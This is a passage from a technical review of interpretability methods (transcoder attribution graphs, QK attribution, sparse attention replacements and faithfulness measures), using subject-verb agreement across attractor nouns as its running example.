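In the article task, the "accountant" and "say *an*" features are active at the same token, so a graph can show the step between them without explaining attention. In agreement across an attractor, plurality has to get from "keys" to "cabinet" through attention, and a transcoder graph takes the attention pattern as given. The graph can show that plurality came from "keys", but not why the model read from "keys" instead of "cabinet", which is the syntactic part of the task.

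### What frozen attention hides

In the earlier numerical example, a head put 0.6 of its attention on "keys" and 0.2 on "cabinet", which activated the "plural verb next" feature. Swapping the two attention weights changed the words' contributions to 0.4 and −0.9 and switched the feature off, although the activations and fixed weights stayed the same. The graphs of the correct and mistaken predictions would show that the influence of "cabinet" grew, but neither has a node that could explain the change.

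Transcoder graphs don't explain why a head attended where it did, according to *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). They also don't show which heads carried an edge, because each edge is a sum over every head and chain of heads between two features. Kamath and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the original graphs, write that the missing explanation of attention makes the graphs useless for many prompts. The graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* freeze attention in the same way. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), still describes attention routing as something such graphs don't explain.

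### The head that carries number

The best evidence on how number gets from the subject to the verb comes from work without transcoders. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied Gemma 2B, the predecessor of Gemma 2 (2B). They used pairs of English sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, differing only in whether the subject was singular or plural. For example, "The executive that embarrassed…" calls for "has", while "The executives that embarrassed…" calls for "have". They used activation patching, in which they ran the model on one sentence of a pair, replaced a single component's output with its output on the other sentence, and measured how much the logit difference changed.

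In the early layers, patching at the subject noun had a large effect on the verb. At layer 13, attention moved the subject's number to the last position. One head in that layer had a larger effect than any other, and its outputs for singular and plural subjects differed mainly along a single direction.

A few neurons in the late MLP layers read that direction. The most influential, in layer 13's own MLP, promotes "are" and "were" when its value is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative. The head pushes this value up after plural subjects and down after singular ones. The downward push seems to conflict with Solinsky and Pakhomov's conclusion that the singular is just the absence of a plural mark, but the two results are compatible if the head writes a constant push towards the singular that plural features override.

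Ferrando and Costa-jussà then tested the direction they had found in English on Spanish sentences. Adding it to the head's output made the model choose plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it had the reverse effect. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same, so the direction seems to carry little besides number.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar head in Gemma 7B and another in Gemma 2 (2B), although in Gemma 2 the English direction completely reversed the Spanish verb's number only for plural subjects. Their evidence covers two languages and one family of models, but Yao and colleagues also found a head in pythia-1b that carries number along one dimension. Hanna and colleagues' graph for "The keys on the cabinet" is of Gemma 2 (2B), so some of its edges from "keys" probably run through the head found in that model, but the graph has no node for the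 head.

The main head in Gemma 2B attends broadly to the context, rather than concentrating on the subject as in the invented example. A less influential head in layer 17 focuses on the subject noun. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found that the word "that" and the verb of the relative clause receive information from the subject in the middle layers, so the main head could pick up the subject's number from those words.

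The same could happen in "The keys to the cabinet". If one head copies plurality from "keys" to the next word, "to", a later head can read the plurality there without having to select "keys" over "cabinet". A transcoder graph could merge both steps into one edge from "keys" to a late feature.

Other studies have examined where the important heads attend. Gidi and colleagues selected the 20 heads with the largest effects for each model and language. In languages whose verbs change with the subject, these heads put about 29% of their attention on the subject pronoun, compared with 18% in languages whose verbs don't change. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) sorts heads by inspecting their attention patterns and finds some that attend strongly from the verb position to the subject. These findings don't explain what produces the attention patterns.

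### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues' method, QK attribution, addresses that question. Before an attention head has a pattern, it has a score for each pair of positions. For position t, which does the reading, and an earlier position s, the score is

score = xₜ · W_QK · xₛ

where W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total.

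The residual stream at each position is approximately a sum of features, each with an activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ. Substituting both sums into the formula and multiplying out gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(xₜ) · aⱼ(xₛ) · (vᵢ · W_QK · vⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Each term of the double sum pairs a query-side feature active at t with a key-side feature active at s. The last factor of each term contains only trained weights. But in the many models that use rotary embeddings, W_QK depends on the distance between the two tokens, so this factor is fixed only for a given distance. The calculation also treats the normalisation scales as constants.

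Suppose a "verb due" feature is active at "cabinet", the position that does the reading, with an activation of 2.0. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Key position | Key-side feature | Its activation | Fixed weight with "verb due" | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "keys" | "noun" | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| "keys" | "main subject" | 2.2 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| "cabinet" | "noun" | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

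The scores are 1.9 for "keys" and 0.8 for "cabinet". The difference of 1.1 gives "keys" about three times as much attention as "cabinet" (e^1.1 ≈ 3), which matches the original weights of 0.6 and 0.2. If "main subject" were active at "cabinet" instead, the two scores and their attention weights would swap, and "plural verb next" would stay off.

This gives the attention weights a cause that researchers can trace further back, by asking what activated "main subject" at "keys". They would need to check that label, because the model processes text from left to right, so the feature's activation at "keys" can depend only on "The keys" and not on "to the cabinet". The feature might only represent "first noun in the sentence", which would pick out the wrong noun in "Beside the keys the cabinet is".

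QK attribution explains the score for one pair of positions, but the attention weight also depends on the scores for all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues compute the attributions at every position but have no automatic way to find the important reasons a head did *not* attend somewhere. For agreement, knowing the two competing nouns in advance partly solves this problem. Subtracting the score of "cabinet" from the score of "keys" cancels the two "noun" terms and leaves "main subject", much as tracing a logit difference removes features that promote both verb forms.

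The number of feature pairs is another difficulty. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs per head for every two positions. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look instead for a few interpretable, low-dimensional subspaces of the query-key space. They apply this method to semantic categories and to features that bind related items together, but not to agreement.

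*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the features that matter for what a head copies need not be the ones that determine where it attends. Agreement is a likely example. In the invented numbers, the head copies "plural noun" but attends to "keys" because of "main subject". A good agreement head should attend equally to singular and plural subjects, so the possible shortcut of examining only the features it copies would miss the syntactic feature.

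### Which heads carried an edge

Researchers have to know which heads to examine before they can use QK attribution on a graph. Transcoder features are often many layers apart. Suppose ten layers with eight heads each lie between two features. In each layer, the information can pass through one of the eight heads or bypass them all, which gives 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible routes.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge can then pass through at most one head at a time. The part of an edge carried by head h, which they call its head loading, is

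loading = aₛ · aₜ · (vₜ · W_OV · vₛ) · Aₜₛ

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, vₛ and vₜ are their directions, W_OV is the head's OV weight matrix, and Aₜₛ is the head's attention from t to s. Only the heads with the largest loadings need their attention explained.

This solution uses SAEs in place of transcoders, so it loses the main advantage of transcoders, which is that the steps through MLP layers are linear. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting connections may be hard to interpret or specific to one prompt. They also tried combining transcoders with SAEs on the attention outputs, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

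Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept the transcoders but retrained the model to use fewer attention connections. They gave every query-key pair a gate that can shut off attention completely, then trained the model to close as many gates as possible without predicting text noticeably worse. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to 3.50.

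They then trained cross-layer transcoders on both the original and the sparse GPT-2. To measure a head's share of an edge, they recomputed the edge with that head blocked and subtracted the result from its original value. This avoids listing the routes, but a route through two heads counts towards both heads' shares. Across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge required 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs in the sparse model and 3.4 times fewer heads. Computing the shares for one graph took minutes instead of hours.

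The tasks included completing names, choosing a larger number and giving opposites, but none involved agreement. The simpler graphs also describe the retrained sparse model rather than the original GPT-2. If the original finds subjects by combining weak evidence from many positions, the sparse model may have learned a different method.

### What QK attribution has explained so far

Kamath and colleagues' case studies all use Claude 3.5 Haiku, and none is about grammar. The study closest to agreement with an attractor uses a multiple-choice question, because the model has to select one of several candidates, here 1776, 1945 or 1865 as the year the Second World War ended. The earlier transcoder graph showed only that "B" features at option B led to the answer "B".

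Using QK attribution, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to "correct answer" features on the tokens of the right option. These heads favour correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context calls for a choice. To check this, the researchers weakened the features at option B and added them at another option, which shifted the model's answer. But they couldn't fully trace how the model had identified 1945 as the correct answer, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. An explanation of agreement could likewise reach a "main subject" feature without showing where that feature came from.

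Another case shows that the same source can have opposite effects through different heads. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both prompts, the features that lead to the answer get strong input from fairly similar features at "banana". But that input comes through different heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. The answer reversed when "yellow" features were replaced with "red" ones only in the computation of these heads' attention. Freezing the attention patterns would have hidden this comparison between the colour and the fruit.

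The interventions also show why testing a single head may be misleading. On a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Kamath and colleagues stopped this by removing "name of aunt or uncle" features from the attention computation, but only when they did so in roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending, later heads start to. When they froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough. If agreement has similar backups, an experiment that disables one head while the rest can adapt will underestimate that head's normal role.

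### Replacing the attention layers too

A more direct solution would be to replace attention layers with sparse, readable components, as transcoders do for MLP layers. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report several attempts, which they describe as preliminary. One was the multi-token transcoder, whose features read from one position and write to another. Each feature has its own attention pattern, a fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns.

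When they limited each feature to one head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They interpret this as evidence of attention superposition, in which one behaviour is spread over several heads. By comparison, the number signal in Gemma 2B is unusually concentrated. But multi-token transcoders take their attention patterns from the original heads, so they can't explain those patterns.

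Jermyn and colleagues also tried to learn matched pairs of query and key features that would reproduce an attention pattern, which would avoid having to consider the huge number of possible pairs. But about a thousand features accounted for nearly all of the reproduced pattern, and all of them were for induction, in which the model repeats what followed an earlier occurrence of similar text.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, had more success with a method called Lorsa. Like a transcoder, Lorsa learns to predict a layer's output from its input, but the layer is an attention layer. It uses thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and only a small fraction of them are active at any token:

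| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

Lorsa computes its own attention patterns. Its heads share query and key weights in groups, because giving each head only one query-key dimension made the copy much less accurate. This sharing could suit agreement, since heads in one group could use the same pattern to find the subject, with one copying its number and others copying other properties. A head with a one-dimensional output is also a natural match for the number direction that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found. In automated tests, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features. He et al. identified heads for induction, counting upwards, abbreviations and arithmetic, but did not test agreement.

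The same research group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia users can generate graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs have separate nodes for attention. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that the display lists, for each of these nodes, the features and query-key pairs that contribute most to the node's attention from one position to another.

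These are the missing pieces in the graph for "The keys on the cabinet", provided the errors Kamath and colleagues encountered when replacing attention outputs don't obscure them. The example in the announcement was about state capitals. No published study seems to have applied QK attribution or a sparse replacement for attention to grammatical agreement.

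## Do the fixed connections amount to a general rule of agreement?

An attribution graph explains one prediction, but "a plural subject takes a plural verb" is a rule about every sentence. Virtual weights are the same for every input, so a large positive weight from "plural noun" to "plural verb next" might let us read the rule from the trained weights without running the model. So far, reading the weights this way has worked mainly for simple connections, such as those from particular words to the features that respond to them. Many large virtual weights have no effect on real text, and the usual way to filter them out requires data about which features are active together. That filter also ignores connections through attention, which agreement across an attractor depends on.

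### Large weights that do nothing

Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer research model. Many of the connected features had no clear relation to games, which they attribute to interference. All features share one residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so their vectors can't all be at right angles. Nearly every pair of features therefore has a nonzero virtual weight, and some of these weights are large by accident. Even a large weight has no effect if the two features are never active on the same text.

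The number of pairs makes this worse. The smaller of the two CLTs that circuit-tracer supports for Gemma 2 has 426,000 features, which form roughly 90 billion pairs. Even if only one pair in a million had a large weight by accident, there would be about 90,000 misleading connections.

To correct for interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a statistic about how the two features behave on real text. They call the result the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

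TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[aⱼ · aᵢ] / E[aⱼ]) · Vᵢⱼ

Here Vᵢⱼ is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations, and E is the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the average activation of feature i, with each token weighted by the activation of feature j. If the two features are never active together, the fraction is zero and the connection disappears.

Suppose that in some sample "plural verb next" has an activation of 1 on ten tokens and is inactive elsewhere. (All the numbers are invented.)

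| Source feature | Virtual weight | Average activation when the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Python import" | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "plural noun" | 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| "end of a noun phrase" | 0.05 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| "singular noun" | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The virtual weights alone make "Python import" look like the main cause of plural verbs. TWERA removes "Python import" and correctly ranks "plural noun" first.

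But the result depends on the sample. In a text full of subjects like "the key and the lock", plural verbs often follow singular nouns. If the average activation of "plural noun" fell to 0.8 in such a text, its TWERA would fall from 1.6 to 0.4, even though the trained weights would be the same. Ameisen and colleagues also found that many tiny virtual weights had large TWERA values, so the correction does much more than remove accidental connections. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object to TWERA for this reason.

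TWERA also underestimates inhibition. In the table, "singular noun" has a strong negative weight, which captures half of the rule, that singular nouns should suppress plural verbs. But when one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are rarely active together, so TWERA makes the connection look unimportant.

TWERA's most serious limitation for agreement is that it covers only the direct path through the residual stream at one position. In "The parents", the model predicts the verb from the noun's position, so TWERA could include a connection from "plural noun" to "plural verb next". In "The keys to the cabinet", the model predicts the verb from the position of "cabinet", so information that "keys" is plural has to reach that position through attention. The part of the rule that TWERA can capture is therefore close to "agree with the most recent noun", a heuristic that fails on attractors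 such as "cabinet". Ameisen and colleagues considered also computing a fixed weight for every attention head, but this would leave out chains of heads and would be useful only with an explanation of where each head attends.

They had more success restricting the features than adjusting the weights. For addition, they ran all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least ten. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed into features for answers that end in 5. Researchers could do the same with a large set of minimal pairs for agreement. The "singular noun" feature would be active in many of the prompts, so its negative weight would stay in the map. This approach also uses data, but only to choose the features.

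### What researchers have read from weights

Golimblevskaia and colleagues' WeightLens method predicts a feature's tokens from its strongest connections, then runs the model to check them. The candidate tokens come from the embeddings that best match the feature's encoder vector and from the descriptions of earlier features connected to it. The check uses each token without any context.

This produced a description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 (2B) and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 (1B). According to an automated judge, the descriptions were about as clear as those based on the passages that activate a feature, or clearer. But they more often missed some of what activates the feature.

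A layer 20 feature in Gemma 2 is active on the word "all". The tokens that best match its encoder vector are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. The feature also has a very strong connection from an "all" feature in layer 18, and the same connection appears in the attribution graph for "The team completed all". The weights therefore revealed a connection that the model uses, though only between two features for the same word. WeightLens comes closest to grammar with a group of late features that link a word to its usual continuation, as in "apologize for" and "will be". These patterns depend on the word just before, not on a subject further back.

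The final check is a problem for agreement because "keys" alone would activate a "plural noun" feature, but not a true "plural subject" feature, which depends on context. The check would therefore remove the features that distinguish "keys" from an attractor, along with the accidental connections. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a feature for Python plotting code has a strong and seemingly sensible connection from a feature for "plots" and "plotted". WeightLens rejects these words because they don't activate the plotting feature on their own. Features of this kind are most common in the middle layers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, where WeightLens described the fewest features.

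WeightLens also reduces words to their dictionary forms, so "key" and "keys" both become "key". This simplifies descriptions of topics but removes grammatical number, so a study of agreement would have to skip this step.

### Traces and broken geometry

In a 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" and note that researchers have often found general algorithms by studying many related prompts together. In their main example, addition, other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task show "lookup table" features, each for a particular combination of inputs, and no helix. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not the geometry.

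Ameisen and colleagues see less of a conflict. They think the addition features carry out essentially the same method as the helix, in high-precision and low-precision versions. They also show that some lookup features are unavoidable because a feature adds up its inputs and then applies a threshold.

A feature can't detect whether subject and verb match in number just by adding one contribution for the subject's number and one for the verb's. Its total input over the two matching cases (both plural, both singular) would equal its total over the two mismatched cases, so if both matching cases exceeded the threshold, at least one mismatched case would too. The model first needs separate features for "both plural" and "both singular". To predict a verb, it can do without a general matching feature and use one rule for plurals and another for singulars.

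Grammatical number has a much simpler geometry than a helix. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the main agreement head in Gemma 2B writes number mostly along one direction, and Yao and colleagues found something similar in pythia-1b. A transcoder can still split that direction across several features. Features can't have negative activations, so representing both singular and plural takes at least two, and narrow features could divide it further. For example, the graph for "The keys to the cabinet" might contain a feature for plural tools, and the graph for "The parents" one for plural relatives. The two graphs would then have no plural feature in common, even if both features push the model in the same direction.

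Fixed weights could reveal that these features do the same job. Suppose a head copies only number, which it reads along a direction r and writes along a direction n. The fixed weight from feature i to feature j through this head is then

eⱼ · W_OV · dᵢ = (eⱼ · n) · (r · dᵢ)

Each source feature needs only one number, which measures how far its decoder vector points along r, and each target feature also needs only one. For 1,000 noun features and 100 verb features, 1,100 numbers would replace a table of 100,000 weights. That would be a general rule for what the head copies, and researchers could test it by checking whether the real weights fit this form. The rule would hold only approximately in a real head, since heads usually copy other things too. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that weights between transcoder features describe the replacement model's algorithm, which may differ from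 the original model's.

### When two circuits differ

A general rule should also work across languages and vocabularies. Harrasse and colleagues tested the first with cross-layer transcoders for small models they had trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

H = −Σ p_l · log p_l

Here p_l is the share of the feature's active passages that are in language l. They rescale H so that a feature active in only one language scores 0 and one equally active in all five scores 1. A feature split evenly between two languages scores 0.43.

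In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. This suggests that the models process much of a sentence's meaning with features shared across languages and then choose words with language-specific ones. The pattern appeared even in a model trained without English.

Function words seemed to be an exception. Harrasse and colleagues report that circuits for determiners, such as "a" and "the", "remain largely language-specific". But the function-word prompts they show are "It was a piece" and "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup"), which call for the prepositions "of" and "de", and neither preposition has to agree with anything. They also grouped the features by hand. Their result is therefore weak evidence about agreement and doesn't contradict Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding that an English number direction also works on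 Spanish verbs. A model could carry number in a shared form through its middle layers and still use separate late features to choose English "are" or Spanish "son".

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models handle agreement differently for common and rare nouns, although they didn't use transcoders. Their prompts called for "is" or "are" after a subject and an attractor, with both nouns drawn from the same frequency band. They found circuits with ACDC, an automated search that removes connections between attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time and keeps those that matter for the task. They ran it three times for each of five sets of nouns in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

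The circuits kept about 90% or more of each model's accuracy on average, and removing them left almost none. They also differed between frequency bands. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, circuits from two different bands had an overlap of 0.54 (the connections found in both, divided by those found in either). Repeated searches within the same band had an overlap of only 0.59, so most of the difference between bands came from the search itself and is little evidence that the model has a separate mechanism for rare nouns.

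Each band's circuit also worked on nouns from the other bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues began with the connections common to three bands, added the rest of one band's circuit, and measured how much accuracy improved. The improvement on the other bands was 94–99% as large as on the circuit's own band. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the five models, where accuracy improved by 1.9 percentage points more on the circuit's own band.

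To check that this test could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task with two known routes to the answer. The connections found for one route did not help with the other. The agreement result is therefore good evidence that the same heads and MLP blocks process common and rare nouns in much the same way. They did not test whether those blocks use the same features for both.

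Comparisons between transcoder graphs need the same caution. ACDC's results vary because several connections can do the same job and small differences decide which one it keeps. Narrow features and pruning thresholds can also make two attribution graphs look different, even though the graphs don't come from such a search. High overlap is hard to interpret too. Marks and colleagues found that two kinds of agreement circuit shared over 85% of their features, but we would need to know how much circuits found in repeated runs on one construction overlap to tell whether the remaining difference is meaningful.

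A transfer test for transcoder features would have to work differently, because a feature for plural relatives is inactive in a sentence about keys. Researchers could instead add that feature's effect to the model's computation as it processes "The key to the cabinet" and see whether the model switches to "are".

### Labelling and merging graphs automatically

Researchers have to group the features in each graph to find what many graphs have in common, and doing this by hand can take one to two hours per graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model to do this. The model describes each feature based on five passages that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes, then uses the descriptions to group the features into supernodes. This costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph.

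They compared the result with 15 graphs that people had annotated. A second language model had to pick out a supernode's member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 81–83% of the time for automatic groups similar in size to the human ones, and 67% for the human groups. These scores are averages over all 15 graphs, so they don't measure how well the method works for grammar. On arithmetic, the method's labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

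The method ignores where in the prompt a feature is active, which would matter for agreement. In "The keys near the cabinets", it could put the plural features of both nouns in one group, although only "keys" is the subject.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, grouped features by how they responded to several variations of the original prompt. They tested the groups by swapping them between prompts. On state capitals, the swaps changed the answer to the intended one in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features. The other tasks also concerned facts, such as a company's founder, and the success rate fell to 18.9% for painters' first names.

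Their naming rules would need changes for grammar, because they treat words like "is" and "the" as merely functional and name features after words with more content. A feature that promotes "are" could therefore never get the label "say *are*". The swap test would suit agreement well, since researchers could exchange "plural subject" and "singular subject" groups and check whether the verb changes.

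Both methods label one graph at a time. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines many prompts. For each unit, it measures how much of the unit's activation comes from each input word and how much the unit adds to each candidate for the next word. It then groups units that are similar on both measures, on average across the prompts in which both units appear. *ADAG* uses a model's own neurons, although the method can also work with transcoder features. The tasks were state capitals, addition and harmful medical advice, none of them grammatical.

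This approach seems best suited to agreement. Over a set of minimal pairs, the input profiles could separate units that depend on the subject from units that depend on the attractor, and the output profiles would separate units that promote "are" from those that promote "is". But *ADAG*, like transcoder graphs, leaves out how the model sets its attention patterns, so the merged groups wouldn't show how it picks out the subject.

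## How faithful are transcoder circuits to the original model?

"Faithful" can mean at least four things for a transcoder circuit, each with its own measure. Ameisen and colleagues report results for all four:

| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the transcoders reproduce the MLP outputs? | Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% (18-layer research model), 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
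| Does the whole replacement model predict the same words? | Prompts with the same top next token | 50% (18-layer model) |
| Does the graph run through features instead of errors? | Replacement score | 0.61 on one prompt |
| Does the original model respond to interventions as the graph implies? | Rank correlation between influence in the graph and measured effect | 0.72 |

A good result on one question doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. None of these figures comes from agreement prompts, and no published study seems to report the first three measures for them. The interventions on planned words in the a/an and is/are tasks address only the last question. The rest of the evidence comes from ordinary text, factual or numerical prompts, and artificial tasks.

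### A small error can contain the grammar

Average reconstruction error, like average prediction loss, is a poor measure of how well a transcoder preserves grammatical information. If grammatical number accounts for 1% of the variation in an MLP layer's output, a transcoder with an 11.5% error could lose it entirely.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors* points out that SAE circuits and transcoder circuits define the error node the same way. But an SAE's error is only a failure to reconstruct a vector, while a transcoder's error can also include computation that the transcoder never learned.

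This error can become much larger on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Most agreement prompts are ordinary English, so the error should be smaller for them.

One way to reduce the error is a skip connection, the extra linear path in skip transcoders. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, tested this by substituting each kind of reconstruction for the real MLP output and measuring how much the model's prediction loss rose:

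| Model | Active features per token | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders did best throughout. Plain transcoders did worse than SAEs on Pythia-160M, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues had found them as good or better on other models. The plain transcoder's loss also rose when it had more active features, which should have lowered it. Training may have gone badly in that run.

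Paulo and colleagues expected the lower error to produce better circuits, but they didn't build any. Two of them later helped test that expectation.

### Better copies, worse graphs

The 2025 review by Lindsey and colleagues compares transcoder designs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 (1B). Lower reconstruction error generally went with a higher replacement score within a design, but not across designs. In GPT-2, skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but usually no better replacement scores. In Llama, skip PLTs seemed to offer some advantage, though less than CLTs did.

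According to the review, this happens because a skip connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. In an invented example, a skip transcoder's features account for 70% of an MLP output, its linear path for 20%, and its error for 10%. If half of what enters the linear path comes from earlier errors, only 80% of the output traces back to features, the same as for a plain transcoder with a 20% error. The whole linear path lowers the reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from features counts toward the replacement score.

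For the review, researchers also fine-tuned all the layers of a GPT-2 skip PLT together so that the whole replacement model's predictions would match the original's. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance in MLP outputs (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.23 |
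| Replacement score (higher is better) | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The predictions improved considerably, but the layers didn't become more accurate and the replacement score fell slightly. This may be because the transcoders learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which improves the final prediction without making any single step more like the original. The researchers did not pursue the method, but they suggest that a different balance between the two training goals might work better.

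Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) were a clearer improvement. They generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs even with the same number of parameters, although the review describes PLTs as not dramatically worse. Matching parameters is important because Ameisen and colleagues, who found a gap of 0.61 against 0.37, compared dictionaries with the same number of features, which gave the CLT far more parameters.

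Even a high replacement score doesn't guarantee a useful graph for a given prompt. According to the review, error nodes are often so prevalent that they block the important circuits.

### Do interventions confirm the graphs?

Ameisen and colleagues tested the connections in their graphs by ablating every feature on 20 prompts and measuring how much each later feature changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores, so features with more influence in the graph usually had larger effects in the model. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output.

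Influence has no sign, so Ameisen and colleagues compared it with the absolute size of each effect. A graph could therefore score well on this test while confusing features that promote "are" with features that promote "is", a distinction essential to agreement.

They also ran a broader test, making the same small change in the original model and the local replacement model and comparing the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). Squaring 0.8 gives 0.64, so about a third of the original model's response, measured by squared length, lay in directions that the replacement model didn't predict.

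The mismatch grew with each further layer. The two models' responses differed even more in size than in direction, perhaps because the replacement model holds the normalisation scales fixed. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both models, so the comparison excludes any mismatch caused by changes in where heads attend.

Larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLP outputs better, but on this test their replacement models' responses were slightly less similar to the original model's. PLTs and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities, although the CLTs had better replacement scores.

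Many of Ameisen and colleagues' experiments on particular circuits nevertheless worked. These experiments usually changed a whole group of features and checked only whether the output moved in the expected direction, which is much easier to predict than the full response of later layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level, with reasonably good predictions a few layers ahead and much worse ones further on.

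### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

CLTs in particular can misrepresent a model's causal steps because their features can write to every later layer. Suppose a model computes B from A and then C from B. A CLT feature for A can write both B and C directly. The outputs are then correct, but the graph shows A causing C without going through B, and B appears to be a side effect.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this in a tiny network whose mechanism they had set by hand. Its four inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 or −1, and it checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

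e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum inside the last ReLU is 0, so i is 0.

They trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of these each activated for one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final one. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. A PLT cannot do this, because its first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output.

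On these 16 inputs, the CLT would pass every test except intervention. Its reconstruction is perfect, so the replacement model gives the right answers and the graph has no errors. But setting e to zero in the example above changes i to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 in the original network. In the CLT, i is computed directly from the inputs, so it stays at 1.

Lange and colleagues argue that the training penalty encourages such shortcuts. Activating another feature in a later layer adds a new term to the penalty. An extra decoder vector on an active feature increases the penalty much less, because the penalty uses the joint length of the feature's decoder vectors. If a feature has one decoder vector of length 1, a second of the same length raises the joint length to √2, about 1.41, instead of 2. The tanh function in the penalty reduces the increase further.

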